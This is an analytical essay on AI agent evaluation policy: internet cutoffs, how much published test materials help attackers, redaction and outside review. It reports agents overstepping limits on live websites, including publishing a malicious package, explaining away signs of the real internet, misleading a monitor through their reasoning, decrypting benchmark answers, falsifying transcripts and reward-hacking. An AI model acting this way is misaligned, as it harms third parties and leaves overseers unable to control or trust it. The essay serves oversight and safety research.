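An instruction not to use the internet is a more useful second layer of protection than a claim that the agent has no access, because the instruction applies whether the network is open or closed. A mistake that opens the network also makes the claim false, so both protections fail at once, but the instruction remains in force. The instruction also makes the transcript easier to interpret. An agent that uses the internet after being told it has no access may be disobedient or merely confused about whether the website is real. If it had been told not to use the internet, that confusion would be a much weaker excuse.

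The experimental support is indirect. In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders far less often after the institute added a sentence ruling out everything not listed as in scope. That result supports writing explicit limits, but the institute did not compare an instruction with a claim. Researchers could easily do so in a simulation by changing only that sentence.

Telling an agent not to use the internet has drawbacks. It may suggest to the agent that it could, and perhaps encourage it to look for a connection. It also changes what a propensity test measures, since an operator in ordinary use may not think to forbid anything. Evaluators who want to test how an agent behaves under vague limits should do so only where every target is simulated. Agents also sometimes disobey, as Astra did in a few runs, so the instruction can't replace a closed network.

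### Anthropic's October cutoff

The August practices cover cyber evaluations, but most of the cases Anthropic reported on 9 October came from ordinary tasks on live websites. Until then, Anthropic had cut off internet access only for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. It then extended the cutoff to all its internal evaluations, and dropped some public benchmarks or moved them offline.

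According to Search Engine Journal, the cutoff will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch behaviour like that in the reported cases. The company uses automatic tools to detect and block such behaviour in most evaluations and in most of its staff's work with agents based on its frontier models. In tests on the reported cases, the tools blocked every one.

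That check is necessary but fairly easy, because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to catch. A perfect record on a few cases also leaves much uncertainty. If there had been 20 cases and they were a fair sample of future ones, tools that miss about one case in seven could still have caught them all. A harder test would use new kinds of misbehaviour that the tools' builders had not seen.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met the condition. It has agreed to let METR independently review its earlier cybersecurity incidents, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. A similar review of the blocking tools would give outsiders more reason to trust a decision to restore access.

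The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is also extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, and is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions. The company does not expect training alone to be enough.

As of late November 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have announced an end to the cutoff. When it confirmed the Georgia case on 25 October, it said only that it had taken steps to block such actions.

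The cutoff makes Anthropic's tests less like real use of its models. The October report announced no change to web access in customer products, so customers' agents may use live websites while the agents in Anthropic's evaluations cannot. Tests on saved pages may miss faults that appear only when a site responds, such as Haiku 4.5's mistaken belief that one more confirmation page would follow. Anthropic plans to keep searching transcripts, including those from its own staff's use of Claude, and may find some of these faults there, but only after the agent has acted on somebody's website.

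### How the rules differ

| Organisation | Starting point | When an agent may get live access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal evaluations | No live access | After Anthropic confirms that its safeguards reliably catch the reported kinds of behaviour |
| Anthropic, outside cyber evaluators | No internet in the sandbox | If the evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope |
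| METR | No internet in a new Hawk sandbox | If the task or the person launching it requests access; in cyber evaluations, only if the agreed scope explicitly includes it |
| OpenAI | Saved pages for training and most evaluation | In evaluations that OpenAI thinks need it |
| UK AISI | No automatic access | If the evaluators actively justify it |

All four organisations now restrict internet access by default, which is a reversal for UK AISI's cyber ranges. The institute says it already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into the ranges. It is also introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

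The organisations differ more in what they require before allowing internet access. Anthropic's condition concerns control, so an evaluator with a reliable monitor might meet it without a strong reason for going online. UK AISI requires a reason, but its open tests also had one, which was the wish for realism. Its new monitoring should help, but the institute has not said that a monitor must prove reliable before an agent gets access. METR's rule for cyber evaluations depends on what the parties have agreed to include, which at least gives them an occasion to consult the targets' owners.

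Neither UK AISI's rule nor Anthropic's requires consent from the people an agent might reach. An evaluator with a good reason and a reliable monitor could satisfy both rules and still send the agent to the website of someone who doesn't know about the test.

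## Does publishing test materials make harmful agents cheaper to build?

Even a fully isolated test produces materials that someone could use to build a harmful agent. Some of these materials make that much easier than others.

### Two costs and the people between them

The uplift from an artefact is the difference between two costs:

uplift = cost of a working harmful agent without the artefact − cost with it

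Building a harmful agent takes money, working time and time to learn missing skills. A builder without the test materials can still use public models, free scaffolds and published research, and may also be able to make a substitute with little money or time.

Uplift matters most for people whose means lie between the two costs. Someone who cannot afford the lower cost still can't build the agent, and someone who could afford the higher cost could have built it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone". People in this zone can apply published knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A rough estimate of the harm that publication adds is

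added harm = N × p × h,

where N is the number of people in the zone, p the chance that one of them acts, and h the average harm if they do.

The formula leaves out people who could already build the agent but would save time by using the published materials. They might use that time to pursue more targets, and for well-funded groups this may be the larger effect.

### An example with invented figures

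Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000/t people could spend at least t hours building a harmful agent, so 50 people could spend 200 hours and 2,000 could spend five. If each person has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, and each attack does $50,000 of damage, every person in the zone adds $500 of expected damage.

| Invented case | Hours without the artefact | Hours with it | People newly able | Expected damage |
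|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of prompts | 200 | 180 | About 6 | $3,000 |
| The same prompts, after a free agent includes equally good ones | 180 | 180 | 0 | $0 |
| A working solution | 400 | 5 | 1,975 | $987,500 |
| The same solution, after free agents improve | 40 | 5 | 1,750 | $875,000 |
| The same solution, after nine in ten machines have a patch | 400 | 5 | 1,975 | $98,750 |

Publishing the working solution saves about 20 times as many hours as publishing the prompts, but it enables more than 300 times as many additional people to build a harmful agent, because far more people can spare five hours than 180.

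When better public tools are available, publishing the prompts no longer helps attackers at all. The hours saved by publishing the solution also fall, from 395 to 35, but the number of people it newly enables to attack falls by only about a tenth, because most of them still couldn't spare the 40 hours an attack would take without it. An evaluator who looked only at the hours saved would wrongly conclude that the solution had become nearly harmless.

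A patch reduces the number of machines on which the attack succeeds, but leaves the attack as easy to run as before. The patch may also show attackers where the flaw was, which makes the attack easier to work out without the published solution.

The uplift from published test materials can also grow as public tools improve. Today's freely available agents may be unable to follow a published attack plan that a stronger one could follow next year. Evaluators can't withdraw the plan by then, so they have to consider future tools before they publish.

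### Scores, task descriptions and prompts

A published score can help someone choose a model for a harmful agent, or persuade them that building one is worth trying, but it gives them no working parts, so they still have to build the agent themselves.

A task description gives someone building an agent a goal and perhaps a way to measure progress. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) leaves evaluation benchmarks such as Cybench out of its comparison of training datasets because they contain task descriptions rather than transcripts or instructions to learn from. A description is more useful with an automatic checker, because the builder can then try many versions of an agent and keep the ones that work.

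In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone could improve an agent this way without outside help. They used an open-weight coding model from the Qwen2.5 family and capture-the-flag challenges written for high school students. The basic agent solved 58% of the 36 test challenges on a single attempt. The researchers raised that rate by more than 40%, which would take it above 80%, using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor at a cost of less than $36. The best method was having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure.

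Publishing a set of ordinary prompts for similar tasks therefore gives a builder little uplift, because they can get a comparable gain for about the price of a restaurant meal. Harder tasks may cost more, and the model is old. Much of the gain came from repeated attempts, which require a target that the builder can reset. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance of succeeding on one attempt and about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in four, but a real login page may lock the account before the fourth attempt.

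A published jailbreak can save an attacker more work than a published ordinary prompt. An expert at UK AISI needed 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Defeating those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours, because the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The second model also had stronger safeguards, so publication does not explain the whole difference. A company can often block a known jailbreak on its own servers, but it can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

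### How much does a scaffold add?

UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its cyber tests, including the system prompt and tools. The same model then scored nearly 10 percentage points higher than with the institute's previous best scaffold. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (units of text a model processes) that a basic scaffold needed. Customers pay for tokens, so publishing the improved scaffold could save someone building a harmful agent most of that running cost, as well as some specialist work, unless an equally good scaffold was already free.

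For coding, free scaffolds now often come close to the best. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared AI companies' own coding scaffolds with METR's general ones and found no significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop in 50.7% of resampled comparisons.

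A coding scaffold may still make an agent cheaper to run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found up to 40-fold differences in tokens per solved task, while success rates stayed within 8 points of each other. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment banking work, the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

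Other studies found that scaffolds had much larger effects on success. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a simple scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a biology agent called Latch. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the same model's scores on a test of general assistants differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

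Some of these gaps may be partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a difference of up to 27 points between scaffolds, but it used only 15 tasks with one attempt each, and estimated that relying on a single attempt adds about 13 points of noise.

Most of these comparisons also overstate uplift, because they compare a good scaffold with a poor one. A builder would compare a newly published scaffold with the best one already available for free. By that standard, another general coding scaffold probably adds very little. A specialist scaffold may add more, as Latch did when it beat Claude Code by nearly 14 points. UK AISI's cyber scaffold probably belongs in this group.

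None of these studies timed people building a harmful agent with and without a published scaffold, so they don't show how many hours a release would save. UK AISI has run a similar comparison in biology. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people who used only the internet. Researchers could test a scaffold in the same way, with a harmless task of similar difficulty.

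### Environment code and working solutions

Published environment code saves set-up time for someone building a harmful agent and gives them a place to practise. They may get only one chance to attack a live system, but they can attack a copy, reset it and try again.

This code already takes little work to make for standard hacking challenges. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 challenges from a public teaching archive into working environments. Setting up one challenge by hand can take an expert up to an hour. Their automated method, which uses an open-weight model to write the set-up files, averaged half a second per challenge, and 98% of the environments passed every check in three separate rounds. Publishing a few more environments of this kind would save someone building a harmful agent almost no work.

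The code for a whole cyber range would save someone building a harmful agent far more work. An accurate copy of a real organisation's network would be the most sensitive environment to publish, because an attacker could rehearse on it without alerting the organisation.

A working solution is a complete attack, but it is useless outside the test if its target is an invented puzzle. If it exploits a flaw in popular software, it works against any unpatched copy. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some flaws take very little expertise to exploit once someone has the right code. For those flaws, the Goldilocks zone extends to people with hardly any skill, as in the five-hour case above.

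Solutions can also help an agent with the task they describe. When Zhuo and colleagues gave models public write-ups of the challenges as hints, with the flags removed, success rates rose by as much as 64% in relative terms. They found a matching write-up for only 23% of the challenges.

### Transcripts as training data

A transcript of a successful run contains the solution and the steps, mistakes and checks that led to it. Someone building a harmful agent can use the transcript to *fine-tune* another model (train it further on examples).

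Zhuo and colleagues collected successful runs from two open-weight models and kept 486, at most two per challenge. They fine-tuned three sizes of another open-weight model, Qwen3, on these transcripts. Success on three hacking benchmarks rose by up to 9.9 percentage points, and the largest model solved 31.9% of the challenges on the first attempt. Wei and colleagues improved a model with only 33 transcripts of its own successes on practice tasks. When they doubled the training on the same 33, the model's attempts became less varied, so it benefited less from repeated tries.

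Fine-tuning can pass on working habits as well as facts. In *CyberForge* (2026), a small model checked the result after editing code in 20.7% of tasks before fine-tuning on a "teacher" model's work, and in 82.7% afterwards. A habit like this could help with many tasks, so a transcript would probably keep some of its training value even if the attack code were deleted.

A builder can also make training transcripts without help from evaluators. Zhuo and colleagues made theirs with models that anyone can download, and *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used language models to turn public write-ups into invented transcripts without running the challenges.

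Evaluators' transcripts could be more useful for building harmful agents if they came from a frontier model with its safeguards off. Ordinary customers can't easily produce such transcripts, so publishing them would release some of the output that the safeguards normally block. Zhuo and colleagues' results do not show how much these transcripts would help, since both of their teacher models were open-weight.

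### When publication helps the defenders

Publication also informs defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe analyzed this effect after OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 models in 2019, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students published their own version to show that the delay was futile. OpenAI's critics cited the practice in computer security, where researchers usually warn the software's maker about a flaw before publishing it.

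Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosing flaws makes sense for software because defenders can act on what they learn. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates install it on millions of machines. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the disclosure.

Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Many misuses of AI exploit human habits, which are even harder to change. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and people can't just stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

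By this reasoning, evaluators can more safely publish a solution that exploits a software flaw once most users have installed the patch. Waiting helps much less with messages that persuaded people to send money, because no software patch can make people less vulnerable to persuasion. Evaluators should therefore not apply the same waiting period to both.

Shevlane and Dafoe analyze only the effects on security. They say the wider benefits of open science could still justify publishing something that helps attackers more than defenders.

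### Does it matter that similar material is already public?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask about a release's *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist without it. An analyst first has to describe the threat and who would carry it out, then establish the existing risk and defences. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties.

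They wrote this framework for open-weight models, but the same steps work for a scaffold or a transcript. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also found that open-weight models added little risk when used to search for software flaws automatically, but a good deal when used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The finding about software flaws dates from February 2024 and is a poor guide to the hacking agents of late 2026.

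The framework stops an evaluator from treating information as dangerous when anyone could find it with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. And clear evidence of added risk may appear only after somebody has used the material, when it is too late to withdraw it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject part of this approach. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow, and ignore the arguments that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or that a paper adds only a little to existing work.

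Small releases can add up. If ten teams each publish something that cuts the remaining work on a harmful agent by a tenth, together they reduce a 200-hour job to about 70 hours. However, withholding an exact copy of a freely available scaffold protects nobody. An evaluator can therefore consider what is already public when judging a single release, and estimate the combined effect of many releases when writing a general policy.

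### Christiano's case for openness

Paul Christiano, who had encouraged ARC Evals to work on dangerous capabilities, wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in 2023. He wanted evaluators to share tasks, results, and agents' strengths and weaknesses, along with details of agent design that they could not easily separate from the results. He was answering people who feared that sharing would speed up AI development and bring forward the risk of AI systems taking control. He says little about criminals using the materials.

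Christiano mainly argues that people manage risks better when they know what AI systems can do. A developer that underestimates its own model will protect it too little, and governments respond to demonstrated capabilities. People who build language models already know roughly what they can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

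Christiano also thought that progress on agents might be good in itself. An agent that works through steps people can read is easier to check than a system trained as a black box. If developers neglected agents for years, a small investment later could produce a sudden jump in ability. He guessed that each day of progress gained by improving agents now would give back about half a day later, when time would be more valuable.

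Commenters on the post disputed this second argument. One expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make the agents hard to audit. Anthropic later found cheating in its training environments, so that objection has held up better than Christiano's view that agents might become as useful as people before they seriously gamed their rewards. The same commenter still favoured sharing information about capabilities, and Christiano replied that either of his arguments was enough on its own.

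Another commenter thought the main question was what people would have tried anyway. If somebody is about to release a reckless agent, testing a similar one in a controlled setting first is an improvement, but it may not be an improvement to build a more capable harmful agent than anyone would otherwise have attempted.

Christiano weighs public understanding against faster progress, but his estimate leaves out misuse, so it can't settle whether to publish a working attack. His argument is strongest for scores and plain descriptions of what an agent did. A government can learn that a model took over a company's network without receiving the code the model used, although outside experts may have to trust the evaluators' account of the result.

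### What outsiders can correct

Outsiders have found many faults in published tests. Zhuo and colleagues found four bugs in the public archive they used, and *Cyber-Zero* corrected faulty challenges affecting 6% of existing capture-the-flag benchmarks. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 of the 100 challenges in one benchmark because nobody could solve them. Faults like these can make a dangerous agent look weaker than it is.

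Some faults show up only in the transcripts. When METR read transcripts of runs where the companies' coding scaffolds did unexpectedly badly, it found that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 runs failed because the scaffold and the grader used different copies of a program, which made the grader crash.

Replication also requires details of the scaffold. Changing the scaffold can halve a model's score, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second team that gets a different result therefore needs to run the same scaffold, or at least read an exact description of it, to tell whether the first team made a mistake or used better tools.

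Defenders can use the materials too. A company could train a monitor to recognise attacks using the same transcripts that would teach a small model to carry them out. But attackers can also learn from published defences. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model built to both write and detect fake news. When Grover's creators used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the creators retrained the detector on many new examples. A company that publishes attack transcripts to help other defenders can therefore have good reason to keep its own monitor private.

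## What do evaluators publish, redact and withhold?

Evaluators decide separately whether to publish, redact or withhold a test's scores, software, tasks and transcripts. In 2023, ARC Evals did not publish its transcripts or the details of its agents, so outsiders could not rerun the agents or check the transcripts for mistakes.

Evaluators have since released much more code. In 2025 Anthropic published the code for its study of agentic misalignment. The study put models in an invented company and tested whether they would blackmail an executive or leak secrets when the company planned to replace them. Anthropic released Petri later that year. UK AISI has followed Inspect with an Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems it uses to run its evaluations.

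| Material | What anyone can use | Restrictions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Tasks, simulated tools and scoring code | Its creators hold back 30% of the tasks | So that later models cannot learn them |
| Agentic misalignment study | Code for the scenarios | None on the code | To help others do further research |
| Petri | The auditing software and sample instructions | None on the software | No single organisation can find every way a model might fail |
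| METR's tasks | Code for a sample, with short summaries of others | METR holds back the rest of the code | To keep the tasks out of training data |
| Inspect | The framework and more than 200 ready-made tests | None on the framework | To share evaluation methods with other researchers |
| Engineering Playbook | Guidance, with code for parts of the system | UK AISI holds back the other parts | None for the parts it leaves out |

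UK AISI argues that every team attempting serious evaluation has had to build the same supporting systems, and it wants others to be able to run evaluations "without starting from zero". Other groups have used Inspect, the framework it released. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and more than 240 people have contributed code. UK AISI says it publishes its infrastructure where it can, but does not explain what prevents it from publishing the rest.

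A government can use the institute's published results for RepliBench without seeing the tasks.

Software that can run any test is the easiest to release, because an attacker can already get something similar for free. The case for releasing Petri and the agentic misalignment code is less clear, since they include prompts written to bring out bad behaviour. But the victims are invented, and the prompts reveal what a model tends to do without teaching it to do anything new.

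### Reasons for secrecy other than misuse

A test loses value when its answers leak. Suppose a model can solve 40 of a test's 100 tasks, then memorises leaked solutions to a representative 30 of the 100. It will now score 58, the 30 it memorised plus 28 of the other 70. The developer will overestimate the model's capabilities and may add unnecessary safeguards.

Publishing a propensity test can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises the scenario may behave well there and badly elsewhere. The agentic misalignment scenarios are especially exposed to this problem because journalists and researchers have retold the blackmail story so often.

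Transcripts can also influence later models by example. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic suspects that a model trained mainly in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. A public transcript of a model reasoning this way about the real internet would add another example to the text developers collect for training. One transcript among billions of documents probably makes little difference, so this concern applies more to releasing large collections.

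Evaluators also withhold material to protect outsiders. A transcript of a real break-in may contain the victim's name, its customers' data and a weakness it has not yet repaired. Publishing the weakness could give attackers uplift, but the customers would have a claim to privacy even if it were fixed.

Companies also withhold text for commercial reasons. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". In the second case, the company weighs its own interests against the public's, and the public cannot see the information in question.

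Commercial and safety reasons for withholding material can be hard to separate. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the details were commercially sensitive and might also provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

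His safety argument resembles the worry about faster progress that Christiano tried to answer in 2023. The argument is reasonable, but it supports hiding the same facts a company would want to hide from competitors anyway. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. An outsider therefore can't tell from the redactions how much the safety argument mattered.

### Private tasks, canary strings and encryption

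Evaluators have several ways to release part of a test or limit who can read it. Most were designed to keep tests out of training data, and they offer much less protection against a person who wants to misuse the material.

A *private split* is a part of the test that its makers never publish. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public tasks or similar ones. This assumes the two parts are equally hard, which the makers can arrange by dividing the tasks at random.

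A small private split can reveal only a large leak. AgentHarm's 30% amounts to 33 of its 110 basic tasks. Suppose evaluators scored each task as a pass or a fail, and a model had a true success rate of 50% on both parts. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.25/33 + 0.25/77) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points. The model would have to do about 20 points better on the public tasks before evaluators could be fairly sure that the gap was not due to chance.

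Testing a commercial model on a private split can also expose the split, because the company that runs the model receives the prompts. Evaluators therefore cannot use AgentHarm's private tasks on the models that most people use, unless the company agrees not to keep the prompts. They can still run the tasks on open-weight models on their own machines.

A *canary string* is a long random marker that evaluators put in their test files, including AgentHarm's. Developers can search their training data for the marker and discard any file that contains it. If they don't, evaluators can give a model the beginning of the marker and ask for the rest. A model could not guess a random string of that length, so one that completes it must have seen it.

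Canary strings depend on developers' cooperation, and they have failed at least once. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, had a canary string in its files, but OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. A canary string also fails when someone copies a task into a blog post without including the string.

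Checking whether a model knows the marker can miss a model that read the tasks without memorising the marker, and can wrongly flag one that learned the marker from a discussion of canary strings but never saw the tasks. Evaluators should keep the marker out of any file the agent can open during the test, because an agent that reads a line identifying the file as part of a benchmark would know it is being tested.

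The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton University researchers, compares agents on public benchmarks and has published transcripts from more than 20,000 runs. It encrypts the transcripts but gives everyone the means to decrypt them. A program that collects web pages for training gets unreadable text, so developers don't have to search their data for the transcripts. Researchers need only one extra step to read them.

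The encryption therefore guards against automatic collection, which may keep answers out of a model's training data. It doesn't reduce uplift, because an attacker can decrypt the material with the publicly available key. An agent with internet access can do the same during a test. The Anthropic model that found benchmark answers online in early 2026 first worked out which benchmark it was taking, then located the encrypted answers and decrypted them.

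Evaluators who keep the key private can decide who gets it. METR has used a form of *access on request*, inviting other evaluators to ask for tasks it had not published. This can keep out attackers as well as web crawlers, provided the test's owner can tell who is asking. It also gives the owner power over critics, because a researcher who wants to show that a test is flawed may need the owner's permission to access it.

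Each person who receives the material can also leak it. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may see. Even so, attackers probed its systems in May 2026, which METR (2026) counts as a near miss. An evaluator therefore can't assume that material it withholds will stay private.

Evaluators can also delay publication. Once every new model passes a test, the test's makers lose little by publishing the tasks and transcripts, as long as the solutions don't attack software that people still use. But if nobody sets a release date, outsiders can't tell a delay from a refusal.

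### Transcripts of real incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic promised to publish within a week a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI. It held back the transcripts of the other runs to protect the affected organisations. It said it would work to release them once it could, but gave no date.

On 9 September, almost six weeks after making the promise, Anthropic announced the release of the Mythos 5 transcript "so others can build on our analysis". As of late November, it does not appear to have published transcripts from the other six runs.

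Anthropic does not seem to have published the transcript that makes it look best. It published the Mythos 5 run, which by September it considered the most worrying of the incidents as evidence about a model's behaviour. Readers can follow about 1,880 actions and check Anthropic's claim that the model noticed signs of the real internet and then explained them away.

But the four Opus 4.7 runs, which had the worst known effect on a victim, are still private, so outsiders could not have noticed that the July account left out the deleted records. Anthropic also corrected its September assessment a day after publishing it, because it had overstated how many systems its internal research model got into. Readers could not have found that mistake from the published transcript, which comes from a different run.

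Redaction is especially hard in the Opus 4.7 case because the real company had the same name as the fictional target. Readers would want to compare the real company's name and website with the scenario to judge how understandable the model's mistake was, but these details would identify the victim. Anthropic could replace the name with a placeholder, but then readers could see only that the names matched, not how closely the real website resembled the fictional company.

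The published excerpts from OpenAI's agents use placeholders in a similar way. In one, a note replaces an account name, and a general phrase replaces the technique an agent used. Readers can see what the agent thought another agent was doing without learning how to do it. This is a good compromise for explaining an agent's behaviour, but readers can't check from such an excerpt whether the technique would have worked.

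Publishing only a model's reasoning would be a poor compromise, because the reasoning might mislead readers. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, which flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the prompts, tool calls and results. But tool results are often the hardest part to publish, because they contain the victim's passwords and customer records.

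Even a complete transcript may be unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that some transcripts from the incident contained falsified material. Investigators may therefore also need network logs or other records that the agents could not change.

Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria would also be useful for transcripts, since the company has so far decided case by case what to release.

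### What outside reviewers could check

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that without binding regulation, transparency is "the only viable check on AI companies' practices". Outside experts can find faults in safety tests only if they know how the companies ran them. The article cites Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results, and OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

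In those cases the public received little or nothing at the time of release. A company that publishes a redacted document can also show the full version to an outside reviewer, who can check whether the company redacted honestly and whether the hidden evidence supports its conclusion.

METR has done the first of these checks. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's report with and without redactions. It found that Anthropic had marked the redactions accurately and that they were justified on balance. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public did not. METR now puts a short statement about redactions at the top of many of its reports. In the statement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that the companies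 removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the report.

Such a statement is useful because readers of a redacted page cannot otherwise know whether the missing text would change their minds. However, they have to take METR's word for it instead of the company's.

METR has also disagreed with a company after seeing unpublished evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that section relied heavily on material Anthropic did not publish, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff used its models. METR had seen some of this material through other work. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing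 of its questions, and thought the results were of little use for assessing the overall risk.

That review supports part of the complaint about secrecy, because Anthropic had based a safety claim on weak evidence that most people couldn't examine. It also shows that a claim can sometimes be checked even when the evidence is withheld from the public. METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave the evidence out.

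### A conclusion without most of its evidence

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it examined internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

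Some exact results remained public. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, but readers can't examine the evidence for how much of the increase came from AI. METR could also discuss unreleased models under code names.

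The hidden evidence changed what the public learned. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

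Someone who read only the public report would therefore have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving. METR could correct that impression, but other researchers can't easily check whether the correction is right. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, although he thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

A second opinion would be especially valuable here, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers without access can only accept or doubt METR's conclusion, but another group with the same access might reach a different one.

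### Who sets the terms

The terms of access affect how much an outside review is worth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or block their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But if a company can block reviews, the public may see only the ones it was willing to accept, so one uncensored review is weak evidence that the company would also have allowed a damaging one.

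OpenAI allowed a different kind of access after the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at the company for a total of six days. They state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Scope limited that investigation more than redactions did. The published report by Wijk and colleagues gives the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the single week Fortune reported but still omits most of the two months of warning signs. Even complete freedom to publish doesn't ensure that an investigator has seen the evidence that matters.

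According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would require running every model involved, reconstructing what happened from complete transcripts or environments, and interviewing staff. Investigators could then try to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. Some critics want the law to require such investigations after serious incidents, so that companies can't set the terms themselves.

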